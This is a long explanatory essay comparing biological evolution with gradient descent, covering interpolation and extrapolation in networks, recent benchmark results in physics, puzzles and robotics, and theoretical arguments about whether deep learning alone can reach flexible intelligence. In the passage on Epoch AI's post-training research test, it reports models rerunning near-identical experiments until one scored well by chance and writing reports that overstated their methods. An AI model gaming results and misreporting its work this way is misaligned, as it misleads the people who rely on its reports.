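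Even the more generous estimates imply that evolution could add only a small amount of information. About 300,000 generations have passed since the human and chimpanzee lineages separated. Selection could have added less than 40 kilobytes to the human lineage at one bit per generation, or about 150 megabytes at 4,000 bits per generation.

Gradient descent receives far more feedback than selection does. Each step in a model with a trillion weights uses a trillion slopes, although these are not a trillion independent facts, because they all come from the same batch of text.

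A more cautious measure is how much information the weights could retain. Patel considers a version of the language model Llama 3 that has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At 16 bits per weight, the weights have room for about 0.07 bits per token. If each update used 4 million tokens, the weights could retain an average of up to 300,000 bits per update. That is about 75 times the 4,000 bits in the example with sexual reproduction, and an update takes seconds or minutes instead of a generation.

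Patel contrasts this with in-context learning, in which the same model stores about 320 kilobytes for each token it reads, some 35 million times as much. The contrast exaggerates how much the model learns from its input. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each token can carry at most 17 bits of new information. The model must produce most of the 320 kilobytes by processing the token with knowledge already in its weights. The figures still help explain why a model can answer detailed questions about a chapter in its input but remembers a book from its training only roughly.

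The difference in feedback also helps explain what each process produces. Evolution had few bits of feedback to work with, so it had to rely on compact rules and on learning during life. Pretraining can store an enormous number of facts in a network, and storing them lowers the loss.

### What human text brings into the network

Each of these comparisons is less exact when a network trains on human writing, because human intelligence evolved without an existing example to copy. People with evolved brains wrote the text, using languages and methods that cultures had refined over many generations. A network can learn long division from worked examples, although people took centuries to develop the method.

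In a reply to CuriousApe11, the user faul_sname suggests that biological evolution corresponds to choosing a network's general settings, and cultural evolution to improving the process that generates its training data. Karpathy also emphasises the data, calling current models "a kind of statistical distillation of humanity's documents" in an October 2025 blog post that *speaking with ghosts* quotes.

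Training on human text makes it harder to compare how efficiently people and networks learn. A model needs more data than a child, partly because it lacks an evolved brain and cannot touch or move things. But its data also include explanations and corrections that other people spent their careers working out. Children learn from culture too, but few read textbooks on as many subjects as a model does.

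The text also weakens Patel's distinction between knowledge and ways of finding it. Books and forums contain proofs, failed attempts and arguments about how to solve problems, so predicting them may teach a network methods of learning as well as facts. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could cleanly separate the two, because a person who knows less is usually worse at thinking about the world. Karpathy's idea of a cognitive core works only if they can be separated at least partly.

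Only the training procedure is blind, which matters for the argument about blind fitting. Gradient descent fits a proof without any understanding of why it works, but the person who wrote the proof usually understood why. In Kaznatcheev and Kording's account, human understanding also enters through the network's design, because researchers do not invent new algorithms purely at random. Kaznatcheev and Kording admit that their account is not yet quantitative, so it cannot show how much of a model's ability comes from each source.

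If models mostly inherit what people have written down, they should be weakest at things people do without describing them. People have written little about how to move the muscles in their legs, which a zebra can do minutes after birth. Weakness at such skills fits Karpathy's comparison but is not strong evidence for it, because walking was already harder than chess for programs that engineers wrote by hand.

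Human text matters less for networks that learn mainly by acting. A program can learn Go from its rules by playing against itself, without copying human games. Language models also go through reinforcement learning, in which they can discover solutions no one has written down. Karpathy's description of a language model as an imitation of human documents applies less as more of the model's ability comes from such training.

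## Whether fitted networks can go beyond their training data

Gradient descent lowers a network's loss on its training examples and doesn't directly reward it for being right about anything else. Yet language models now solve problems that nobody had solved when people wrote the training text, so fitting must sometimes produce a network that works beyond its examples. Researchers disagree about how far beyond them a network can go, and even about what "beyond" means.

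### Brains and networks as direct fits

Hasson and colleagues call both brains and artificial networks "direct-fit" models. A direct-fit model has a huge number of adjustable connections, which are set by repeated correction against many examples rather than by finding the rule that generated the examples. An "ideal-fit" model, such as a formula in physics, has only a few adjustable numbers and captures the rule itself.

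A direct fit can only interpolate, which means predicting within the range of its examples. An ideal fit can also extrapolate beyond that range, as long as the rule still holds there. Hasson and colleagues argue that interpolation, which textbooks usually treat as a weak way of generalising, becomes powerful when the examples are plentiful and varied, because new cases then rarely fall outside their range.

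Hasson and colleagues' main example is FaceNet, a face-recognition network from 2015 that learned from 200 million images of 8 million people. It could also recognise people who were not in those images, because almost any new face resembles a mixture of familiar ones. They expect that the same network, if trained only on Western faces, would do badly on East Asian ones, as people with similarly limited experience tend to.

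A network with so many weights could also just memorise its examples. In one experiment, a network trained on photographs with randomly shuffled labels learned nearly all of the labels but could not classify new photographs. The same network could classify new photographs when it was trained with the correct labels. Hasson and colleagues conclude that direct fitting works only if the world has structure and the examples cover it densely and widely. The network also needs enough capacity, a suitable objective and some pressure against extremely complicated solutions.

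They draw a detailed parallel with evolution:

| Evolution | Learning in a brain or network |
|---|---|
| More organisms are born than survive, and they vary | The learner samples a large and varied set of situations |
| Genes preserve past adaptations, and mutations adjust them | Connections preserve past learning, and further learning adjusts them |
| Genes combine to produce very different organisms | Connections combine to produce very different behaviour |
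| The environment weeds out poorly adapted variants | An objective function favours useful changes to the connections |
| Improvements build up over generations | Improvements build up over examples |

The parallel extends to failure, since they liken a network facing inputs unlike its training data to an organism outside its niche.

The first row of the table is the weakest, because selection discards most variants, while a network learns from all its training examples. The comparison with an organism outside its niche also leaves out learning within a lifetime. Rats and people often do well in places where none of their ancestors lived, because they can learn after they arrive. A network with fixed weights can do this only if it can learn from its input.

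### The sine-wave experiment

Hasson and colleagues trained a small network, with three hidden layers of 300 neurons, to take a number $x$ and output the height of a sine wave at that point. It learned from 10,000 slightly noisy examples with $x$ between −5 and 5. The researchers then tested it on new points between −15 and 15.

Between −5 and 5, the predictions lay almost exactly on the wave. Outside that range they were badly wrong, even though the wave repeats. A second network, which learned to continue waves over time, behaved the same way. It trained on waves with 2.5 to 4.5 cycles per second, but never exactly 3 or 4. It could continue waves at 3 and 4 cycles per second, but not at 1, 2, 5 or 6.

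The researchers then retrained the first network on 30,000 points between −15 and 15. This time the curve followed the sine wave only in the middle, and a random process determined its shape on either side. The network predicted new points along the whole curve accurately, whereas the sine formula would have failed on both sides.

The two versions of the experiment show that the network failed at first because the original examples fit two worlds equally well, one in which the wave continues and one in which it stops at 5. No learner could be right about both worlds from those examples alone, which is why Hasson and colleagues mention the no free lunch theorem. The sine formula succeeds in the first world only because someone chose a formula that repeats.

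The network's inductive bias didn't favour a repeating wave. If its neurons use the common activation function that is straight except for a kink at zero, its output is a chain of straight segments, the last of which continues forever. No setting of the weights can make such a network follow a sine wave indefinitely. An evolutionary algorithm adjusting the same weights would have the same limit, so the experiment doesn't show a weakness of gradient descent in particular.

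A single input also makes it impossible to test how a network handles points within the training range that are far from any example. With 10,000 examples spread over a range of ten, there is one about every 0.001, so every test point in the range has a very close neighbour. An image of a handwritten digit in a standard collection has 784 pixels, and covering every combination of just ten brightness levels per pixel would take $10^{784}$ images. Networks learn to read digits from about 50,000 images, so they must use some structure in the images rather than rely on having seen nearly the same picture before.

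The network's input is a single number, which has no parts to recombine and no room for instructions or worked examples. The experiment therefore can't show whether a network could learn a new rule from its input, as language models do.

### What counts as outside the data

With one input, it is easy to see where the training examples end, but Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that this intuition fails for realistic data. They use a common definition in which a new case requires interpolation if it lies inside the convex hull of the training examples and extrapolation if it lies outside. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the examples. For points on a line, it is the stretch from the smallest to the largest, and for points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around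 them.

For points scattered evenly through a ball with $d$ dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if the number of examples exceeds roughly

$$\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

when $d$ is large. With 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion examples. The reason, which *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had also pointed out, is that nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies close to its surface. In a 100-dimensional ball, more than 99% of the volume is in the outermost 5% of the radius.

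Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real images. They used a trained network that describes each photograph with 512 numbers, and looked at random selections of those numbers. With 10 numbers, 90% of new photographs from the ImageNet collection fell inside the hull of about a million training photographs. With 20 numbers, 26% did, and with 30 only 1%. By this definition, networks that classify new photographs well are almost always extrapolating. They conclude that being inside or outside the hull does little to predict whether a network will be right, and that the field needs better definitions.

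Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that they measured in the wrong space. For example, suppose the training examples are points on a circle, including ones at 40 and 50 degrees, and the new case is the point at 45 degrees. The new case lies between two examples when measured by angle, but it lies outside the convex hull of the training examples when measured by position on the page, because straight lines between points on a circle pass inside it.

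Bonnasse-Gahot looked for the equivalent of the angle by compressing the activity of the last 128 hidden neurons in networks that classify small images. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to reconstruct the activity without losing accuracy. In this compressed space, most new images lay inside the hull of the training images. More accurate networks needed fewer numbers. Closeness to training examples predicted correct answers better than being inside the hull did, as one would expect of a system that interpolates.

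Compression can be misleading, as Balestriero and colleagues had warned. Every corner of a cube lies outside the hull of the other corners, but a flat picture of a high-dimensional cube can put some corners inside the hull of the others. Bonnasse-Gahot's method partly guards against this by checking that the compressed version still gives the right answers, but the result depends on the space used. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that classifying images still takes significant, though limited, extrapolation when 64 numbers describe each image.

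Both sides can be right about the same network, because its training produced the space in which new images lie between old ones. The network places a photograph of an unfamiliar cat among those of familiar cats because it has learned to ignore differences in lighting and background. Calling this interpolation describes the network's success but doesn't explain how it learned what to ignore. The claim that networks can only interpolate therefore puts little limit on what they can do unless someone specifies which differences count.

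### Filling gaps and following a procedure

A more useful distinction is between comparing a problem with similar past ones and carrying out a procedure that works for every problem of that kind. A learner that has seen many sums of three-digit numbers could estimate a new sum from the nearest ones it remembers, but that won't help with 20-digit numbers, because it has never seen anything close.

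A learner trained on three-digit sums can add numbers of any length if it works column by column. Each column contains two digits and perhaps a carried 1, so the learner needs to know only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, plus the rule for moving left. A 20-digit sum as a whole is far from the training examples, but every step in it is familiar. A network could solve very unfamiliar problems in this way even if each of its steps were an interpolation.

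A network can also extrapolate by writing down a rule. A language model that sees points from a sine wave may recognise the pattern and write a short program to calculate the sine. The program will extrapolate correctly even if the network's own numerical guesses would not. People do the same when they extrapolate with a formula.

One way to tell the two kinds of learning apart is to set a problem for which the nearest known solution gives the wrong answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents, includes such a problem. It asks for the Page time of a particular black hole, a turning point in how the hole gives up information. A published paper solves a similar problem with five dimensions, but this one has four, so the equations have to change. One of the paper's authors took about a day to adapt them.

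Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged and got the wrong answer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got it right. Gradient descent trained all four models, so it alone can't explain why two of them copied the old solution.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Guanghan Ning tested Claude Opus 5 on Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzles. The model stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with a model that was trained on a certain genre of puzzle, although the test cannot show what Anthropic trained it on.

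### New problems in physics and mathematics

The black-hole question was one of 50 unpublished problems that Chandra and colleagues collected from specialists across theoretical physics. A leading expert in the relevant area could typically solve one in a day or less without AI, while experts in neighbouring areas would need much longer. Each problem had a numerical answer that was hard to guess. The agents could run code but received no human hints. The researchers tested each agent once with web access and once without.

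| Agent | Solved with web access | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra's solutions cost under three dollars each on average. The researchers at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but then found errors in the experts' own solutions. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) reports similarly strong results in quantum field theory, with twelve models scoring above 95%.

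These scores are hard to explain as recall of the answers, which were not publicly available. Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out leaks, however, because some of the experts had used AI while solving their problems. The agents did remember a great many methods, since they did nearly as well without the web, even on problems that required formulas from particular papers.

Most of the problems required applying a known technique in a new setting, and many contributors wrote theirs by changing something in a calculation they had already published. Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems. The results are therefore good evidence that models can apply a known procedure to new cases, but little evidence of whether they can invent one.

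The one problem that no agent solved was the reverse task of finding an equation that would produce a given curve, much as someone might look for the rule behind Hasson's sine wave. This failure is weak evidence of a general inability, because the intended solution also required reading the question's wording loosely.

Solutions to open problems are better evidence of invention. Chandra and colleagues list several that AI agents have found, including one to the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Another proves a conjecture about percolation on an infinite grid, where each link is open with some probability. Above a critical probability, the open links form an infinite connected cluster. The conjecture says that no such cluster exists exactly at the critical probability, in any number of dimensions from two upwards. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores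 on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions a third, GPT-5.6 Sol's solution to the cycle double cover conjecture about networks of points and lines.

No training text contained these proofs. A proof that covers every number of dimensions also can't be an average of nearby examples, because it has to hold in cases nobody has checked individually. In some cases that Chandra and colleagues cite, the people prompting the agents had no formal mathematical expertise, so they probably didn't supply the ideas.

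In 2020, Hasson and colleagues thought that direct-fit models seemed unable to develop mathematical and logical systems, though they left open how far such models might go. Proving a theorem is easier than developing a new branch of mathematics, but it still requires the kind of general reasoning that they contrasted with interpolation.

Mathematics also suits these agents unusually well, because somebody else has already stated the problem precisely and an agent can try many approaches and discard those that fail a check. A list of solved problems shows what the agents can do, but not how reliably they do it, because it leaves out the problems they tried and failed to solve.

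### Where open-ended research goes wrong

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more direct test of invention, in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to devise a new method of post-training, the training that follows pretraining. For comparison, Epoch used a recent method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

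GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, or 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. It seemed to have achieved this by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and both wrote reports that made their methods sound newer and more effective than they were.

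Newer models that probably knew the SDPO paper from their training still fell short of its results. GPT-6 Astra came closest by rebuilding part of the method, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several bad results. This suggests that some of the difficulty lay in making the idea work, not only in thinking of it. The test covered a single discovery, which Epoch chose because people had already made it. Many capable researchers might also fail to match a successful paper on demand.

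Another study, described in R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI. Each agent had six days to investigate its question and write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had read the literature, run hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts, each using less than half its budget. But they were bad at choosing which hypothesis deserved more work and at noticing when an approach had failed.

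The reviewers had worked on the same questions and had their own views on how to answer them, so they were not neutral. Still, the agents' own automated reviews had raised many of the same objections, and the agents mostly failed to act on them. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the study by AI as Normal Technology, describes a lack of creativity and judgement as the main limitation. Chandra and colleagues have a similar impression from physics, where they find agents poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the original is too hard.

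A likely explanation for these failures is the kind of feedback available. A mathematical argument can be checked step by step, so reinforcement learning can reward a model for getting it right. It is much harder to reward the decision to abandon a line of research, because nobody knows at the time whether that decision is correct. Distance from the training data alone does not explain the failures, because models have read an enormous amount about machine learning but struggled with ordinary research in it while solving famous problems in mathematics.

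### Unfamiliar games

The ARC puzzles come closest to measuring how quickly a system learns something new. In the first two versions, the system sees a few examples of a pattern and has to apply it. Models can now solve most of these puzzles. In September 2026, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*, Astra scored 95% on the second version and Fable 5.1 scored 90%.

Smaller systems have improved too. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams scored above 85% in that year's contest on the second version, using programs that can run without an internet connection. The winner scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

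The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and even the goal by trying things. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each level, a system that succeeds gets

$$\left(\frac{\text{actions a human needed}}{\text{actions the system needed}}\right)^2$$

up to a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. A system that needs ten times as many actions as that person scores only 1%.

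When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve all of its games and no leading model scored above 1%. The scores then rose quickly:

| Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, March | Official | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Official, which discarded its reasoning after each action | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | OpenAI's, which kept its reasoning | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Official | 30.2% |
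| GPT-6 Astra, September | Standard, which let it keep notes | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, by October | Adapter for the provider's own system | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December | Adapter for the provider's own system | 100% |

The standard score for Astra comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the higher one from EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). If a model were equally efficient on every level, a score of 62.7% would mean it used about 26% more actions than the human player. A score of 100% means the model matched or beat that player on every level.

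The set-up makes such a difference because these models learn a game in context, so they can keep what they find out only in their input or their notes. A model that loses its reasoning after every move no longer has its reasons for the last one. Chollet, the puzzles' designer, accepts general settings that any customer can use but rules out software built for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

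An earlier experiment shows why he draws the line there. Using strategies that people had written for one known game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The people who wrote the strategies had supplied the flexibility behind the first score.

ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence against the prediction that trained networks can only repeat narrow skills, since the models had to discover each game's rules during play. It is weaker evidence that they learn as efficiently as people. The score counts actions but not the thinking between them, and a model can think at length before each action. Developers have also known the format since March, so they could train newer models on similar games. The results on Witness suggest this may have helped Opus 5, and nobody has shown how much it helped Astra.

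### Outside the world of text

Robotics offers a fairly direct test of Hasson's comparison with an animal outside its niche, because language models learn mostly from text, images and code. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 can control robots on tasks it was not explicitly trained for. It scored 64.9% on a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, higher than most AI systems built to control robots. Its predecessor scored 27.6%.

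A test with a simulated humanoid robot shows the limits of this ability. In Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, nine models wrote code to move the robot while separate software kept it balanced. They had five practice runs on each task and could save instructions for themselves before attempting it in rooms with a different layout and lighting. All nine steered the robot through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. GPT-6.2 Astra could play a toy piano and did best overall, completing 61 of 100 attempts.

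None of the models got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed only five dishes in the rack. The main difficulty was grasping. When a model did move a box onto a shelf, it pressed the box between the robot's palms without closing the fingers.

The models' problems with grasping fit the expectation that they will be weakest at things people do without describing them. But some of the difficulty comes from the equipment. In a separate experiment with real robotic arms, Astra stood three bottles upright in 5 of 10 attempts. After researchers gave it tools for adjusting the arms' speed and sending several commands at once, it succeeded in all 10.

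## The arguments from evolution for and against deep learning alone

People use arguments from evolution to debate whether deep learning alone could ever produce flexible intelligence. Test results show only what particular models can do now. Critics argue that blind fitting is too narrow, that networks lack structure that brains inherit, or that the learning problem is too hard for any practical method. Defenders reply that evolution, which was also blind, produced people.

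### Blind fitting and the niche

The argument from blind fitting has four steps:

1. Evolution is blind fitting, and the organisms it produces do well only in their niches.
2. Gradient descent is also blind fitting.
3. Blind fitting of any kind therefore produces only skills that fail outside the conditions that shaped them.
4. Flexible intelligence means succeeding outside those conditions, so deep learning alone cannot produce it.

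The claim about organisms raises the earlier question of whether people count as specialised. If they do, a specialised network could be as flexible as a person. If they don't, blind fitting has produced at least one organism that isn't specialised.

The comparison with gradient descent holds under the conditions described earlier, but neither the proofs of this nor the sine-wave experiment showed that blind fitting itself makes skills narrow.

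Hasson and colleagues, who developed the analogy, do not draw the strong conclusion. They use a common division of thinking into System 1, which is fast and automatic, and System 2, which includes explicit reasoning. They explain much of System 1, such as recognising faces, by blind fitting. They leave open how billions of fitted connections give people compact rules they can state, but they think System 2 must grow out of System 1, because "there is no other substrate" for it. If they are right, explicit reasoning has already developed from blind fitting at least once.

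Goldfeder and colleagues, who call human intelligence specialised, are also optimistic about fitting. They recommend self-supervised learning, in which a network learns by predicting parts of its own data, and they think AI can surpass people through self-play or evolutionary search. They accept the "bitter lesson", the observation that methods that improve with more computing power tend to beat those relying on human knowledge of a subject.

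### LeCun's objection to text

LeCun, one of Goldfeder's co-authors, does reject one kind of deep learning. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he said that training on text alone would never lead to human-level intelligence (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). He thinks language models have succeeded because language is easy compared with the physical world. In his view, they lack a world model, which would let them predict the consequences of their actions and so plan.

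LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, hopes to develop world models from video. These models would predict what happens to objects and concepts instead of predicting every pixel. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that the physical world is too rich and too random for predicting every pixel to be a useful goal.

A world model of this kind would still be a neural network trained by gradient descent. LeCun's objection is about what the network learns from and predicts, so it doesn't support the argument from blind fitting. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, interprets the objection as a claim about learnability. Mathematical results suggest that a large enough network could represent a world model, so the remaining question is whether it could learn one from text. Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of arguments against language models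 are about learnability, even when they seem to be about something more fundamental.

The claim about text is also hard to test on today's leading models, because many learn from images as well. Their uneven results with robots, described earlier, fit LeCun's view that the physical world is harder than language, but the robots' equipment caused some of the failures.

Hassabis took the milder position at Davos that AI might need one or two more breakthroughs. He named continual learning, learning from a few examples, long-term memory and better planning as gaps. A new way of training networks could fill some of them, so his view is compatible with deep learning alone.

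### The structure that evolution supplied

Another criticism concerns what a brain has before it starts learning:

1. People learn quickly because evolution gave their brains useful structure.
2. Artificial networks start without that structure.
3. Training cannot supply it.
4. Engineers must therefore build it in, so deep learning alone will not be enough.

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Gershman, 2017) illustrates the gap in learning speed with examples including the video game Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo while jumping between ice floes. A network trained on about 924 hours of play scored less than a tenth as much as a person who had practised for two hours. The person already knew about objects, goals and danger. Lake and colleagues want machines to have a basic grasp of physics and other minds, to explain events by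 their causes, and to build new ideas out of old ones. They do not insist that these abilities be innate.

Gary Marcus puts more weight on innate structure. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he proposes building AI systems with the innate ability to represent objects and causes and to apply rules to variables. A rule such as "add -ed to form the past tense" works on any regular verb, including one the learner has never heard.

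Hasson and colleagues doubt that brains need much built-in knowledge. They estimate that each cubic millimetre of cortex has about 300 million adjustable connections, and cite studies in which children hear several million words a year. In their view, it would be inefficient for evolution to hard-wire what a child can learn from such rich experience.

By their figures, a child who hears 5 million words a year has heard 50 million by the age of ten, and the version of Llama 3 discussed earlier trained on about 300,000 times as many tokens. Even allowing for what children learn by seeing and acting, people seem to start with some advantage.

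Networks also start with structure that engineers design, sometimes including a separate memory. But the weakest premise is that training cannot supply the rest. Training produced the induction circuit, for example. Evolution built the brain's structure by blind selection, so the value of that structure does not show that an engineer has to supply it. Building it in might still be more efficient than waiting for it to emerge.

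*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* makes a related criticism based on evolutionary developmental biology, the study of how changes in development produce new kinds of organism. It argues that AI needs new design principles, partly because of catastrophic forgetting. Networks can learn several tasks at once, so a lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting. Developers can mix old examples into new training, but an agent that meets millions of situations would have to store and revisit a growing number of examples.

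This is a serious problem for a robot that has to keep learning for years, but less of one for mastering a new game quickly, as models did on ARC-AGI-3. Those models did not learn by the paper's definition, because they did not change, but they still worked out how to play.

### Is human-like cognition too hard to learn?

In a more mathematical argument, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that creating human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable, and concludes that any AI systems created in the short run are "at best decoys". A problem is intractable if the computation it requires grows so fast with its size that larger cases are out of reach. For example, checking every possible 100-bit program involves about $10^{30}$ programs, and each additional bit doubles that number.

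The argument can be written in three steps:

1. To create human-like AI from data, a learner has to find a program that behaves like a person at least slightly more often than chance.
2. No practical method can find such a program from examples.
3. Learning from data therefore cannot produce human-like AI in any reasonable time.

Van Rooij and colleagues describe an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw examples that pair a situation with a human behaviour. Ingenia has to find a program $A$, no longer than a set limit, that satisfies

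$$\Pr\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] \geq \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

Here $s$ is a randomly chosen situation, $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ is the set of behaviours suitable in $s$. If two of ten behaviours are suitable, guessing at random succeeds 20% of the time, and the program has to do only slightly better. The margin $\epsilon(n)$ can shrink as the situations get larger, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of their size $n$.

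The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which computer scientists already consider intractable. A solver can draw examples, each consisting of a string of bits and a label of 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to work out which is true. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Suppose a fast method could solve Ingenia's problem for any source of examples.
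2. Give it examples from Perfect-vs-Chance.
3. If a perfect short program exists, the method will find a program that beats chance. If no short program beats chance, it cannot.
4. Testing the method's program on new examples therefore solves Perfect-vs-Chance quickly.
5. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, no such method exists.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) objects to the words "any source of examples". The proof relies on a method that works on every source a computer could sample efficiently, including one whose labels come from a cryptographic function designed to look random. But Ingenia only needs a method that works on human behaviour, which is highly structured. For example, chess players' moves follow the rules of chess.

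Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would imply that it is intractable to learn whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which a simple program can learn easily. The mistake is to infer that a particular case is hard because the general problem is hard. For example, deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all be true together is hard in general but easy when each condition involves only two variables.

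One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out almost any algorithm, so their behaviour includes examples that no learner could master. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for complicated algorithms. If the training data include the written steps, the learner's task may be much easier. If the data omit something essential, such as a secret encryption key, failure is guaranteed but uninteresting. People may also use only known algorithms, whose code a learner could find in its data.

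Guerzhoy's reply shows that the theorem is about learning in general, much like the no free lunch theorem, rather than human behaviour in particular. It does not prove that human-like AI is learnable. Van Rooij and colleagues present their result as a lower bound on the real difficulty, since Ingenia works under ideal conditions. But learning from every possible source could be much harder than learning from people, in which case the result is not a lower bound.

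The theorem's standard for success is also very low. Writing is a human behaviour, and language models already predict what people write next far better than chance. This shows that a large and varied part of human behaviour has enough structure for gradient descent to learn from, though it does not solve Ingenia's whole problem, because writing is only part of what people do.

### How evolution managed it

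If human-like cognition were too hard for any practical search to find, evolution's success would need explaining. Three of the researchers behind the 2024 theorem had examined a similar problem in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020). The paper considers three theories in which evolution equipped people with mental machinery for making sensible decisions quickly. One of these, massive modularity, resembles the idea of a brain made entirely of niche-tuned circuits. Each module handles one kind of situation and uses only a small part of the available information.

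In this account, evolution has to find a mental architecture $C$ that meets two requirements:

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} m\big(C(p(s)),\, s\big) \geq v_{\min} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{cost}(C) \leq d_{\max}$$

$S$ is the set of situations the animal meets, $p(s)$ is how it perceives situation $s$, and $m$ scores its actions from 0 to 1. The animal's average score must be at least $v_{\min}$, which can be far below 1, and its architecture must use no more than $d_{\max}$ resources.

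There may be an enormous number of architectures to choose from. If an animal perceives 40 yes-or-no features and each module uses three of them, there are 9,880 possible sets of three and about $2.4 \times 10^{33}$ ways to choose ten different sets. A problem with this many options could still be tractable if there were a shortcut, so Rich and colleagues prove that a shortcut that always worked would also solve another problem already known to be intractable. They prove the same for the other two theories, and note that random mutation and cultural evolution face the same limit.

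They also find that evolution could easily produce a mind that considers every possible action and chooses the best, because a short program can describe it. But such a mind would take far too long to decide anything. There is a trade-off between the computation evolution needs to produce a mind and the computation that mind needs to make decisions.

Rich and colleagues would bet that evolution is only part of the explanation, and that it contributed by producing minds that can flexibly choose their own strategies. They suspect the world must also be "friendly", meaning that the problems it presents tend to be solvable. This is similar to the earlier explanation of how selection can favour learning over fixed solutions.

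A world whose problems are easier than the worst case would help gradient descent too. If evolution produced intelligent animals despite worst-case hardness proofs, a similar proof is weak evidence that network training will fail. Evolution's success is not a direct counterexample to the 2024 theorem, however, because Ingenia has to copy human behaviour from examples, whereas evolution could keep anything that survived and reproduced.

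Guerzhoy argues that if producing organisms with human-level language is intractable unless P equals NP, then either P equals NP or human evolution was an exponentially unlikely event. P equals NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. This is an open question, but most computer scientists doubt it. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt their view than to accept such an unlikely event. A simpler response is to deny that evolution's particular problem was intractable, since many individual cases of hard problems are easy even if P does not equal NP.

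### Evolution as an existence proof

David Chalmers uses evolution to argue in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) that people will create AI unless something prevents it. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight. Chalmers reasons that people should be able to produce it too, probably much faster, because they can plan.

Chalmers was writing about AI in general. A version for deep learning alone needs an additional premise:

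1. Blind selection produced human minds.
2. Blind fitting can therefore produce flexible intelligence, at least in principle.
3. Gradient descent on artificial networks can do whatever blind selection did with brains.
4. Deep learning alone can therefore produce flexible intelligence.

The first two steps are a strong argument against the view that blind fitting can only produce narrow skill. The added premise is much less certain, because evolution also shaped bodies, wiring and learning rules, while gradient descent usually changes only a network's weights.

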